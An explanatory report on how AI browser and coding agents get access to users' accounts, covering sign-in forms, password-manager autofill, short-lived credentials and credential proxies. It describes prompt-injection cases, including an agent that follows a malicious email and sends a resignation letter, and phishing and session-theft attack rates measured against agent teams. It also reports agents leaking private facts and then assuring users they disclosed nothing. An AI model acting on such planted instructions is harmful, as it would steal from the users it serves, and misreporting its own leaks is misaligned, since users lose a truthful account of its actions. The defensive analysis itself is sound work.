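MyPCBench would be a good starting point for a proper test. Its set-up program writes the session cookies that keep the 17 applications signed in, so researchers could create an isolated condition by leaving those cookies out. They would also have to make sure that agents could not still get the user's data by running commands on the computer. The Claude models sometimes used commands to fetch this data directly from an application instead of going through its pages.

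The test would also need tasks that don't require an account, in roughly the proportion that people ask for them, to avoid repeating MyPCBench's selection. The same model would attempt every task in three conditions: signed in, isolated, and isolated with a user available for handoffs. Dividing the isolated agent's successes by the signed-in agent's would give the share of usefulness retained under full isolation. The same calculation for the handoff condition would show how much of the loss a user's help could recover.

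The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the effect. Let *δ* be the difference in success rate between two conditions, and *d* the share of tasks that succeed in one condition and fail in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

If isolation cut the success rate by 30 points and the outcome differed on 35% of tasks, 23 tasks would be enough to detect the effect, so the effect of full isolation should be easy to measure. Distinguishing a good handoff system from full access would be much harder. If their success rates differed by 5 points and their outcomes differed on 20% of tasks, the experiment would need about 620 tasks, more than three times as many as MyPCBench has.

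Simulated websites would exclude bot detection, which may account for some of the usefulness agents lose when isolated from user credentials. A second experiment on live websites could vary the login and the browser separately, running each task signed in and signed out, in a browser with a normal history and in a fresh one. If the agent failed more often in the fresh browser even on public pages, the cause would be the unfamiliar browser and not the missing account.

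Researchers would also have to change how they treat an agent that stops to ask for help. ClawBench instructs agents not to ask the user for confirmation or further information. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Comet and ChatGPT Atlas sometimes paused for assistance, and the testers told them to continue without it. Li and colleagues used simulated users who could ask an agent to check with them before acting. In 11.2% of the cases where these users' requests lowered the score, the agent had stopped as the user asked, and the scoring counted the stop as a failure. A fair test of handoffs would let the user answer, count the task as complete if the agent then finished it, and record how many minutes the user spent.

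## ChatGPT's browsers: from signed out to sign-in by the user

Changes to OpenAI's products offer some indirect evidence of how useful logins are to browser agents. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the company several times changed how its agents accessed users' accounts. For less than seven weeks in the summer of 2026, it offered a browser agent that could not sign in to websites.

### Takeover mode

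Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, ran a browser on a remote machine with none of the user's logins. When it reached a login page, it prompted the user to take control of the remote browser, type the password and give control back. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it also prompted the user for help with payment details and captchas, and it took no screenshots while the user was in control. The model received pages only as screenshots, so it never received the password.

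ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025 and kept takeover mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* warns that the handoff could fail and that the agent sometimes had to restart its run or ask the user to take over again. Cookies stayed in the remote browser between tasks, so users did not have to log in every time. Logins did not count towards subscribers' monthly request limit, which was 40 on the Plus plan.

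These agents required more of the user than logging in. On email and financial sites, Operator went into watch mode, which paused the work if the user became inactive or left the page. It was also supposed to ask before sending an email. For the phone-bill task, the user would have had to log in to two sites, watch the agent work in the mailbox and approve the message, which leaves little of the errand to delegate. OpenAI had also trained Operator to refuse banking transactions, even after the user logged in.

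OpenAI had reasons for this caution. Before adding safeguards, it tested Operator on 100 requests like those it expected from users. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, five of them severe or hard to reverse. The mistakes included emailing the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that asking users for confirmation reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

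Attacks were another concern. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes tests in which planted instructions told the agent to fetch sensitive information and leak it. The model resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for a version of Operator. Those figures exclude the monitors and confirmations around the model.

### Logged-in and logged-out mode in Atlas

In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a Mac browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent worked in the user's own browsing session, so it could use any site where the user was already signed in, without a takeover. The user could also choose logged-out mode. In that mode, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent used no existing cookies and signed in to an account only with the user's specific approval.

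Even logged-in mode would not have been enough for the phone-bill task. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not download files or open the computer's file system. It could have found the bill and typed the amount into an email, but it probably could not have attached the document.

The day after the launch, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended logged-out mode for any task that did not require action inside the user's accounts, and logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. For example, he considered asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart safer than telling it to review the user's emails and do whatever was needed.

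In principle, letting the user choose a mode for each task sacrifices no usefulness, because the user can run tasks that don't need an account logged out and the rest logged in. But this protects only the tasks that don't need an account, and only if the user remembers to switch. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, praised logged-out mode but called it unfair to leave such security decisions to users. He also tried Atlas on GitHub and on a banking site, and watch mode did not seem to start on either. The agent kept working after he switched to another application.

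Stuckey's advice also does not fit email well, since users trust their mailbox but strangers can put text in it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that the company's own automated attacker discovered. The user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a malicious email in the inbox, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

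OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks. It also suggested that users sign in only to the sites a task requires, as a compromise between the two modes. This limits the spread of an attack between accounts, but it would not have prevented the resignation, because the malicious email and the resignation letter both went through the same mailbox.

OpenAI has retired the Atlas browser and no longer updates it (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*). Users had from 9 July to 9 August 2026 to save their data (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*).

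### A cloud browser that stopped at the login page

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI also announced ChatGPT Work, a version of ChatGPT for longer tasks. One form runs on the user's computer and another in the cloud (Willison, 2026, *Understanding ChatGPT Work*). Like Operator, the cloud form has its own browser on a remote machine, but at launch that browser worked only on public pages. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser did not accept credentials, use password managers, sign in to websites or complete payments. If a site required any of these, the task stopped.

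This isolated the agent from website logins, but a user could still link a mailbox through a connector. One of OpenAI's examples was tracking a package by taking the details from a connected email account and entering them on a public tracking page. The other examples, such as finding flights or checking whether a shop had an item in stock, needed no account.

OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August, 47 days after announcing ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) suggests using it to check the cost of an X-ray through an insurance portal or to sign up for utilities in a new flat. OpenAI has since added another example, reconciling invoices in a user's accounting software.

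Such a quick change suggests that people wanted an agent that could log in. Meinecke writes in *What Is the ChatGPT Browser and How Does It Work?* that most of the systems a business runs on are behind a login, so agents had been no help with them. He co-founded a company that sells AI training, so he sees many business users but also has a financial interest in their enthusiasm for AI.

However, OpenAI may have planned the change from the start. On its July page, it described the restriction as applying "at launch", and in its notice about Atlas it promised "account login support" in ChatGPT, although that may have referred to the desktop app. Operator and ChatGPT agent had let users sign in through takeover mode, so the August update restored an ability that OpenAI's remote agents used to have. Some subscribers could also use other signed-in agents in those weeks, including Atlas until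 9 August.

The episode is therefore fair evidence that OpenAI considered logins worth the extra risk, but it doesn't provide an estimate of *p*, the share of tasks that depend on an account. OpenAI could provide a rough estimate by publishing the share of cloud browser tasks that stopped at a login page before 25 August. That figure would probably be too low, since users who had read the help page would not have tried such tasks.

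### How the sign-in form works

By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it opens a new website. When the browser reaches a supported login page, it pauses. A second model then checks the login request and where the user's details would go for signs of phishing. The user sees the site's address and a preview of the sign-in form, and can inspect the live page before continuing.

The user types the username and password into the form, or lets a password manager fill them in, and adds a security code if the site requires one. These details go straight to the remote browser. The site starts a session there, and the agent continues the task signed in. According to the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the model cannot see the username or password, and ChatGPT does not store them. If the agent gets stuck, the user can still take over the remote browser from a phone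 or computer.

The phishing check improves on plain takeover. If an agent landed on a fake copy of the phone company's site and asked the user to log in, the user might assume the agent had found the right page. The second model gives some protection against this, though OpenAI has not published how often it misses fake sites.

MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes mixed results on the day after the launch. The reviewer could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Some sites blocked the login, and at other times ChatGPT asked the reviewer to take over, but the controls were frozen or the login panel did not appear. The feature worked better on an iPhone. The login form worked on a site with a simple password, and the reviewer got into Apple's affiliate dashboard by taking over and solving several captchas. The agent then collected the data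 without trouble, so the login was the main obstacle.

Meinecke tested the first half of the phone-bill task by asking ChatGPT to download the previous month's invoice from his mobile provider. The browser found the login page, he signed in through the form, and the agent found and downloaded the July invoice from the German-language site. When he tried to fetch invoices from an Amazon business account, Amazon rejected the browser as an unsupported client. He had not tested sites that only allow login with a Google, Facebook or Apple account.

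A handoff cannot help if the site blocks the browser itself, and a remote browser is easier to block. Willison (2025), in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, found that Atlas identified itself to websites exactly as Chrome does. By contrast, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that site operators can recognise and allow it. Operators that do not want agents on their sites can use the same signature to block it.

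These are two people's experiences, and OpenAI has published no figures on how many tasks its users complete after signing in or how many give up at the form. The share of account-dependent tasks that the form recovers, *r*, is therefore unknown. OpenAI's older safety tests don't measure *r* either. The 13 mistakes in Operator's 100 trial tasks were harmful actions, so a task that Operator failed to finish without causing harm would not be counted. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, which measures its caution rather than how often it completes tasks.

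One of the Operator tests included a login. The prompt contained an email address and password for a DNA supplier's website, and the model reached the required page in all ten attempts. One site is weak evidence, but it suggests that entering a password was already easy for an agent in January 2025. The difficulties MacStories and Meinecke had came from websites' defences and faults in the handoff.

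### What the session still allows

The form hides the password, but the agent can still do almost anything in the account that the user could. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie left in the remote browser also bypasses the second authentication factor.

The browser also stays signed in after the task ends. When Meinecke asked for his March invoice in a new chat, the browser opened his phone account without another login. An agent looking for a restaurant a week later may therefore still be signed in to the phone company, and an attacker could try to exploit that session through a malicious instruction on the restaurant's page. To remove the access, the user has to clear the phone company's site data in ChatGPT's settings.

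Confirmation requests reduce part of this risk. ChatGPT is designed to ask before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or does something else that is hard to reverse. This protection is weaker if the user habitually approves every request. It also does little to stop leaks, because an agent can read a page or follow a link without taking any of these actions.

*AgentTell* shows how information can escape in this way without an attacker. In one scenario, an agent looked up the user's subscription plan on one site and went to another for help. The second site had a guide for each plan and a general page that would have worked just as well. An agent that opened the guide for the user's plan revealed the plan to the site's operator. The leak rate across all scenarios was 61.1%. A general preference for certain options cannot explain this rate, because agents chose the same option only 1.2%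 of the time when the private fact was different.

In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent then assured the user that it had disclosed nothing, so a user who relied on its report would not have known about the leak.

OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to sign in to a utility account and compare plans, a task with much the same structure. The agent would learn the customer's current plan and might then follow links on competitors' sites that reveal it. The size of this risk in the cloud browser is unknown, because *AgentTell* tested a different browser agent on simple mock websites. The study found less than half as much leakage when the earlier task did not require the private fact, so narrow requests may reduce the risk.

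OpenAI has since taken a stricter approach to payments. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began offering to some American subscribers in November. The user reviews each purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The shop receives a substitute for the card number, and neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details. A signed-in session has no comparable limit, since one login gives the agent access to the whole account until the session ends.

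### The phone bill, signed out and signed in

If the user had already linked a mailbox to ChatGPT through a connector that can attach files, the agent in July 2026 would have opened the phone company's site and stopped at the login page. The user would then have had to log in from their own browser, download the bill and give it to ChatGPT to send. Once they had the bill, emailing it themselves would have been quicker.

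With the form, the agent can complete the task if the site accepts the browser. The table shows how many steps the user has to take after making the request, assuming the phone company asks for a code at each login.

| Cloud browser | What the user does | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026, no sign-in | Fetches the bill by hand | Task not completed |
| With the form, first month | Approves the site, enters the password, enters the code, approves the email | 4 |
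| Later month, session still active | Approves the email | 1 |
| Later month, session expired or deleted | Enters the password, enters the code, approves the email | 3 |

Without a connector for the mailbox, the user might need to take up to three more steps in the first month: approving the mail site, entering its password and entering its code.

Over twelve bills, the user would take 15 steps if the session never expired, and 37 if it expired or the user deleted it after every bill. The difference comes from 11 extra logins. If each login takes a minute, keeping the agent out of the phone account between bills takes the user 11 extra minutes a year.

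That is little time, but the calculation leaves out how long the cloud browser pauses at the login page until the user responds. The time also adds up for frequent tasks. An agent that checks a sales dashboard every working day would need about 250 logins a year, which would take more than four hours at a minute each. Scheduling the job would also have little point if someone had to be present every time.

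The user does not fully control how long a session lasts. Meinecke thinks persistent logins make it possible to turn a monthly invoice into a scheduled job, but he made his second request in the same demonstration as the first, so it does not show that the session would last a month. If the phone company ended sessions after two weeks, the user would still have to log in for every bill.

### Browsers on the user's own computer

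OpenAI also offers agents that work on the user's machine. The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser with its own cookies, so the user signs in to each site there and can use a password manager. For tasks that need an existing login, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends its Chrome extension, which uses the accounts already open in the user's own browser. The extension removes the login steps from the phone-bill task but exposes every open account to the agent.

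Claude's desktop app also has a separate browser. As a shortcut, the user can copy cookies from an existing browser and choose which sites to include, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. Banking, email and sign-in provider sites are labeled and listed first, but every site is selected by default. A user who accepts the defaults therefore gives the agent every session on the list, though they could select only the phone company. As in ChatGPT's cloud browser, logins persist, and Claude can use them in later tasks on the same computer.

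## 1Password's autofill for agents and credentials issued for one task

With OpenAI's sign-in form, the user has to supply a password each time a session expires. A password manager, which stores a person's logins in an encrypted vault, can reduce that work to a single approval. The password manager 1Password introduced a version for AI agents, called Secure Agentic Autofill, on 8 October 2025. The agent requests a login, the user approves the request, and 1Password fills in the page without showing the agent the password.

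In 1Password's announcement, *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, Wang (2025) writes that agents stall at login pages and that users often give them passwords so they can continue. The post has no figures on how often this happens, and 1Password sells a product meant to avoid the problem. But users had few other options. According to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, they could either hand over the password or take control of the browser at a login page.

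### How the login reaches the page

The first version worked with Director, an agent from Browserbase, which runs browsers on remote machines. The user pairs Director with the 1Password app on their own computer. When Director needs a login, it sends the app an encrypted request, and the app prompts the user to approve it, for example with a fingerprint. The app then sends the login to 1Password's extension in the remote browser, which fills in the form. The encryption prevents anything between the app and the extension from reading the login. 1Password warns that Browserbase may still be able to tell that the user has an account with a site, even if the user refuses the request.

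A version for Claude followed in July 2026 and runs entirely on the user's Mac. According to 1Password, its app first checks that the program asking to pair is Anthropic's. Each agent session then gets its own cryptographic keys, so one session cannot use a login that the user approved for another. The agent names the site and can add a short reason. 1Password treats both as unverified, and nothing the agent writes can release a login without the user's approval. The user can approve the suggested login, choose a different one, add others or refuse.

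The password has to appear in the page for a moment, so the agent stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. If the submission failed, 1Password clears the fields before the agent starts reading the page again. The agent learns whether the login worked and can see the title, username and saved web addresses of each login the user approved, but not the password or any one-time code.

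1Password fills in a login only on a page that matches a web address saved with that login. If an agent lands on a fake copy of the phone company's site and the user approves the request without noticing, the password still stays in the vault.

### Supported agents, passkeys and codes

In October 2026, 1Password announced a broader product, 1Password for Agents, meant to serve agents including Meta's Muse, Claude Duet, ChatGPT Work and SpaceXSI's Grok Bot (1Password, 2026). Hall (2026) reports in *1Password launches solution for safely using logins with AI agents* that it started with Muse and Grok Bot, with the OpenAI and Anthropic integrations still to come. The separate July version for Claude requires a Mac and the desktop apps and browser extensions of both 1Password and Anthropic.

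In the announcement, Anthropic's product chief, Ami Vora, says that most of the work people want help with is inside their accounts. That would put *p*, the share of tasks that depend on accounts, above a half, but she gives no number. The announcement also has no figures on how many logins succeed, so *r*, the share of account-dependent tasks that brokered access recovers, is as uncertain as it is for OpenAI's form.

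With Claude, 1Password can fill in usernames, passwords and the one-time codes it generates. It does not support passkeys, and sites that use "Sign with Google" may not work. It cannot supply codes sent by text message, because they are not in the vault. It also doesn't fill in payment cards, so the user may still have to enter card details at checkout.

While Claude controls a browser tab, the 1Password extension removes its buttons and suggestions from the page so that the agent can't click them to reach other logins. To sign in to other websites with the extension during that time, the user has to close Claude's tabs. Someone who keeps a passkey for the phone company in 1Password is therefore better off signing in before starting the task.

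### Giving the logins to a separate agent

A developer could instead split the work among several agents and let only one of them handle credentials. Malla and Siby (2026) built such a team in *From Monoliths to Swarms* and compared it with a single agent that had all the same tools. In the team, a dispatcher assigned each task to one of five specialists, such as a shopper or a file handler, and only a credential manager could access the saved passwords.

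In one attack, an email linked to a page at ebuy.shop that imitated Amazon's login page. The user had asked the agent to follow the link, so the agent reached the page in every run. In the other, a shop's checkout showed an error, and a forum post recommended uploading the user's session data to an attacker's site as a fix. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, and each figure is based on 36 runs.

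| Model | Password stolen: one agent | Password stolen: team | Session data stolen: one agent | Session data stolen: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

All four models are now old, and newer ones may resist better. But the credential manager's failure had little to do with its model's age. By the time a request reached it, other agents had summarised the task twice, and the suspicious email was no longer mentioned. When asked for an Amazon login, it supplied one. 1Password's software would have compared the saved address with ebuy.shop and filled in nothing. A simple rule is safer here than a second language model because an attacker cannot persuade it to make an exception.

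The second attack stole session data from the shop's own site, so it did not involve the credential manager. The test made this theft easier than usual because the shop offered the session data as a downloadable file.

Malla and Siby did not measure how many ordinary tasks the team completed, so their study doesn't show how much the separation reduces usefulness, though their logs offer some evidence. In the session attack, the teams running on GPT models failed to carry out the attacker's instructions in 26 runs without noticing anything wrong. In 22 of those, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool that was available elsewhere in the team. This mistake accidentally protected the user and probably explains part of GPT-5.2's better result as a team, but it would leave an honest task unfinished. However, single agents sometimes gave up when they met the checkout error, while the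 teams passed the problem to another specialist.

### After the login

1Password acknowledges that its guarantees end once the agent is signed in. From then on, only the website and the agent's own safeguards limit what the agent does in the account.

1Password's extension keeps an approved login in memory until the agent reports that it has finished or the browser closes, for at most nine hours. Deleting the login from memory doesn't sign the browser out, so the agent can return to the account without asking 1Password until the website's session ends. The Next Web reports that access ends when the task is complete, but this applies only to the login.

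Autofill also isolates the agent less in the Claude version than in the Browserbase one, because Claude's extension works in the user's own Chrome. Autofill doesn't keep the agent out of accounts the user is already signed in to there.

A website may also object to the agent itself. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* relayed an Axios report that major American banks had detected customers' agents inside the customers' accounts. In many cases, customers had given their username and password to an agent the bank had not vetted, which breaks the bank's terms of service. Autofill keeps the password from the agent, but a bank that wants to vet agents first would probably still object.

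### Credentials that expire with the task

A password exists before and after the task it is used for. On servers, software can instead create a credential for one task and let it expire. This is called a just-in-time credential, and it can have much tighter limits than a password.

Infisical, a company that manages secrets for software teams, can issue an agent a session token for one task, such as reviewing code. The team first defines which outside services the agent may contact, and can limit each one to certain kinds of request and certain paths so that, for example, the agent can read code but not change it. The token carries these limits and works only with Infisical's credential proxy, a program outside the agent's sandbox that adds the real credential to each request. Whoever starts the session chooses how long the token lasts. Infisical's examples range from 30 minutes to seven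 days, and a token can also have no expiry. If someone revokes the token early, the agent loses access within about 60 seconds by default.

For a company's own databases, Infisical opens a session instead. An engineer investigating a fault can name the orders database and start an agent, which connects through a port on the same computer without a password. A gateway at the other end supplies the password. The session lasts an hour unless the engineer sets another limit, and Infisical records it for later review. The agent gets new, short-lived permission to use the database password, which may be years old.

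### How much a short life helps

Expiry helps most against a thief who is slow. Suppose a credential lasts for a time *L*, someone steals it at a random moment in that time, and the thief needs a time *d* before using it. If *d* is shorter than *L*, the share of thefts in which the credential still works is

1 − *d*/*L*

and otherwise it is zero. If the thief needs an hour, perhaps because the token turned up in a log that someone has to search, a 30-minute token is always dead by then. An eight-hour token still works 87.5% of the time, and a seven-day token 99.4% of the time. But if the thief's software uses the token within ten seconds, even the 30-minute token works 99.4% of the time. A short life then limits only how long the thief can continue, which is 15 minutes on average.

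None of this affects misuse during the task. An agent that obeys a planted instruction to delete customer records does so while its credential is valid, and it may need only one request. Software can do a lot even in the 60 seconds before a revocation takes effect. In this case, the token's permissions matter more than its lifetime. An agent with a read-only token cannot use it to delete anything, whether the token lasts an hour or a year, though the agent can still leak what it reads.

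### Long tasks and absent users

Short-lived credentials make an agent less useful when its task outlasts them. A five-hour task needs four renewals if each session lasts one hour. The renewals cause little disruption if software grants them automatically, but Infisical also lets companies require a person's approval.

Suppose such a task starts at 10 p.m. and the person who approves sessions goes to bed before 11. The agent stops at 11 with four hours of work left. If the person approves a new session at 7 a.m. and renews it promptly each hour, the agent finishes at 11 a.m. instead of 3 a.m. A five-hour session would have avoided the delay, but the engineer would have had to know in advance how long the work would take. People who are unsure will tend to choose a long limit, which gives up some of the protection.

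For unattended work, Infisical lets an agent have its own identity, and a company can set its policies to approve requests automatically. The agent's software then has to prove that identity. One method uses an ID and a secret stored on the machine, which puts a long-lived credential back next to the agent, though Infisical's sandbox for database sessions blocks the agent's routes to Infisical credentials. Infisical recommends having a cloud platform confirm the software's identity where possible, but a program on someone's laptop usually has no cloud platform to do this.

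Autofill has a similar problem. Each new agent session needs a new approval, and Claude's requests appear in the 1Password app on the user's Mac, so a user who is away from the computer can't answer them. Browserbase's requests can also stall if the 1Password app is locked. Someone would have to be there each working morning to approve the agent's daily check of the sales dashboard, although 250 approvals at five seconds each would take about 21 minutes a year, compared with more than four hours for logins at a minute each.

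### The phone bill with autofill

For the phone-bill task, suppose the user has already paired Claude with 1Password and linked a mailbox through a connector that can attach files. Claude opens the phone company's site and requests the login. The user checks the request and touches the fingerprint reader, and 1Password signs in. Claude then downloads the bill and prepares the email. The totals in the table are for a phone company that asks for a fresh login and a code every month, and a user who approves each email. They include one extra step in the first month, when the user allows Claude to visit the site.

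| How the phone company's code arrives | What the user does each month | Steps over twelve bills |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password generates it | Approves the login, approves the email | 25 |
| By text message | Approves the login, enters the code, approves the email | 37 |

OpenAI's form also takes 37 steps over a year if the user has to log in every month. Autofill therefore saves no steps when codes arrive by text message, although touching a fingerprint reader is quicker than typing a password. It does save steps when 1Password can supply the code too.

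Without the connector, Claude would also have to open the mailbox in the browser. If the user is already signed in there, this takes no extra login. If not, the user could approve both logins in the same prompt if the mailbox uses a password, but would have to sign in by hand if it accepts only a passkey. If the user is on holiday when the bill comes out, the task stops at the phone company's login page until they return to their Mac. An accountant may not mind that delay for a phone bill, but would for a tax payment due that week.

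## Docker's credential proxy for sandboxed agents

Coding agents mostly reach services through programming interfaces, which require a key or token with every request. Developers often supply it in an environment variable, a named value that the agent's programs can read. A planted instruction can then make the agent print the key or send it to a stranger. A credential proxy prevents this by adding the key only after a request has left the agent's sandbox. Docker, whose main product packages software into isolated containers, has built such a proxy into Docker Sandboxes. This product runs each agent in a small virtual machine on the developer's computer.

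### A request to GitHub

A developer might want the agent to list the open pull requests (proposed code changes) in a private GitHub repository. The developer first stores a GitHub token in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the sandbox gets only a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed".

The agent runs GitHub's command-line program, which prepares a request to api.github.com and puts the placeholder in the authorisation header, where the service looks for a credential. Docker's *Architecture* describes how such a request leaves the virtual machine through a proxy on the developer's computer. The proxy checks that the network rules allow the destination, finds the credential that matches the domain, and replaces the placeholder with the real token. GitHub receives a normal authenticated request, and its reply returns to the agent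 through the proxy.

The proxy adds the GitHub token only to requests to six GitHub domains. If a planted instruction made the agent send the token's header anywhere else, the recipient would get the text "proxy-managed" instead of the token.

### Opening encrypted traffic

HTTPS encrypts a request, including its headers, between the program that sends it and the service. An ordinary proxy receives the name of the domain to connect to and passes the encrypted data along, so it cannot change a header. Infisical's *Agent Vault*, which introduces a similar open-source proxy, explains the usual solution. The proxy impersonates the destination, using a certificate (a file used to verify a website's identity) that it issued itself. The agent's program accepts the certificate because the sandbox's settings list the proxy as a trusted issuer. The proxy can then decrypt the request, remove any credential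 the agent attached and add the real one. It sends the result over a second encrypted connection to the real service, whose certificate it checks normally.

Docker calls its own proxy "man-in-the-middle by design", after the attack that works the same way. The proxy can read everything that passes between the agent and these services, and anyone who stole the key it uses to issue certificates could impersonate websites to the sandbox. Infisical therefore guards its own key as carefully as the credentials. Docker's proxy never adds a stored credential to an unencrypted request, because others on the network could read it.

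### What the user has to configure

To set up GitHub, the developer runs one command, and Docker's sandbox already trusts the proxy's certificate. Docker has ready-made settings for eleven services, but GitHub is the only one that isn't an AI model provider or a coding agent. For a payment service or a mailbox, the developer must either use a kit, an add-on that specifies the domain and the header, or enter these details by hand as a "custom secret". Docker still labels custom secrets experimental.

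The developer also has to approve the credentials and domains that a kit from another source requests. If nobody is there to approve them, the sandbox starts without the credential, so an unattended job can run for some time before it fails at the first request that needs it.

Agent Vault takes more work to set up. The user lists the services, installs the certificate and sets a variable that directs the agent's traffic to the proxy. Because the agent could unset that variable, the user also has to block every other route out of the sandbox. Infisical admits the design is "a bit clunky". Infisical's main platform now includes another version, which takes one command to start and a second to launch the agent.

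### Stealing a credential and misusing it

A credential proxy prevents an attacker from stealing a token by copying it. The attacker can still misuse the token by getting the agent to use it where it is. The table shows the difference for a GitHub token that can read private code and delete branches (separate lines of work in a repository), assuming that the agent obeys the planted instruction.

| Planted instruction | Token in the sandbox | Token behind the proxy |
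|---|---|---|
| Print the token | Reveals the token | Reveals the placeholder |
| Send the token to the attacker, who uses it next week | Works if the token is still valid | Fails |
| Copy private code to a public repository the token can write to | Works | Works |
| Delete a branch | Works | Works |

In the last case, the agent sends GitHub a deletion request with the placeholder in the header. The domain matches, so the proxy adds the token, and GitHub deletes the branch.

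The proxy makes misuse easier to stop. If the developer removes the token from Docker's store, running sandboxes lose access to it at once, whereas a stolen copy would keep working until someone revoked the token at GitHub. The proxy also prevents accidental leaks. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* points out that a key in the sandbox can end up in log files, command history or the text sent to the model's provider.

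SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign code, involve the same tradeoff. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the private keys stay on the developer's computer, but by default any program in the sandbox can request signatures made with them. A program can't copy a key this way, but it can use the key to log in wherever the network rules allow.

The proxy protects only the credentials the developer has given it. Many projects keep passwords in a .env file, and the agent can read that file if the developer shares the project folder, even in the mode that stops the agent from changing the original code.

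Docker's agents run without approval prompts by default. Docker's *FAQ* argues that the sandbox already handles the usual reasons for asking, such as preventing destructive commands. That is a good argument for files outside the sandbox, but not for a branch on GitHub, which the agent can delete without asking. Developers whose tokens can delete things have good reason to turn the prompts back on.

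### Where the proxy fails

Websites that rely on cookies are the largest gap for ordinary users. A login form usually sends the password in the body of a request, but Docker replaces placeholders only in headers, so the site would receive the placeholder and refuse the login. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, can also replace placeholders in some request bodies, according to NVIDIA's *Providers*. That might get the agent past the form, but the site would then reply with a session cookie. OpenShell doesn't rewrite cookies or the content of replies, so the agent would hold a working session cookie that it could leak.

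Some services never receive the secret. Programs that use AWS, Amazon's cloud service, compute a signature from the secret and the request, and AWS checks the signature. If a program computes the signature from a placeholder, it is wrong, and swapping text in the header can't fix it. OpenShell discards the signature and signs the request again with the real key. According to NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing*, this method can't handle uploads signed piece by piece, and it rejects bodies over 10 MiB if the signature has to cover them.

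Other failures come from the proxy's certificate. Containers that the agent starts inside the sandbox have their own lists of trusted issuers, so Docker's *Troubleshooting* tells developers to install the certificate there too. In the forum thread *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a user reports that a tool for searching AWS documentation rejected the certificate. The agent used an ordinary web search instead, so the user lost a specialised tool, but the agent may still have completed the task. Programs that accept only certificates their makers chose in advance will not work with this kind of proxy, according to the documentation of devsandbox, a small open-source sandbox.

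A program can also trust the certificate and still get no credential. If a program isn't configured to use the proxy, Docker forwards its traffic by a second route that applies the network rules but adds no credentials. This can happen to programs in containers, and the developer sees a failed request even though the stored credential is correct.

Connections that aren't web requests get no credential from the proxy either. LangChain, whose sandboxes use a similar proxy, lists PostgreSQL and Redis databases among the connections that pass through unchanged. An agent that uses a database therefore needs either the password in its sandbox or a separate gateway, such as Infisical's. Docker's SSH key forwarding lets an agent sign code with those keys, but it doesn't support the older GPG and S/MIME signatures. If a project requires one of those, the developer has to sign the agent's work afterwards.

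OAuth sign-ins pose a different problem because the service sends a new token in its reply. Docker keeps that token out of the sandbox for agents it supports, including Claude Code and Codex, but a kit can turn this protection off. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* warned that signing in from inside another maker's agent could store the real token in the sandbox.

A service may also repeat a key in an error message. For custom secrets, Docker's proxy searches replies for the key and masks it, but it can miss a key that the service has split between two fields. Masking can make a reply unreadable to the program that requested it. When a request uses a custom secret, the proxy returns an error in place of any partial response, which programs use to resume interrupted downloads.

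### Anthropic's and NVIDIA's designs

Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers, keeps credentials in a vault and does not need placeholders. When Claude uses a tool connected to an outside service, a separate proxy takes the OAuth token from the vault and makes the call. In an early design, Claude's code ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them just by persuading Claude to read its own environment. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company did not rely on tokens with narrow permissions because that would have meant assuming what Claude could not do with them.

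Anthropic handles Git, the version-control system, differently. Its set-up software uses the repository's token to copy the code, then builds the token into the sandbox's link to the repository. Anthropic says code in the sandbox can't reach the token, but doesn't explain in the post how the token stays hidden.

Pluto Security tested the service from inside and found that vault credentials stayed out of the sandbox. The agent could see keys in environment variables, shared files or its standing instructions. hi120ki's blog post *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents* describes a form of misuse that needs no planted instruction. Anyone with programming access to a shared workspace could start an agent with a colleague's stored credential and use it to read and change the colleague's Notion pages without learning the token.

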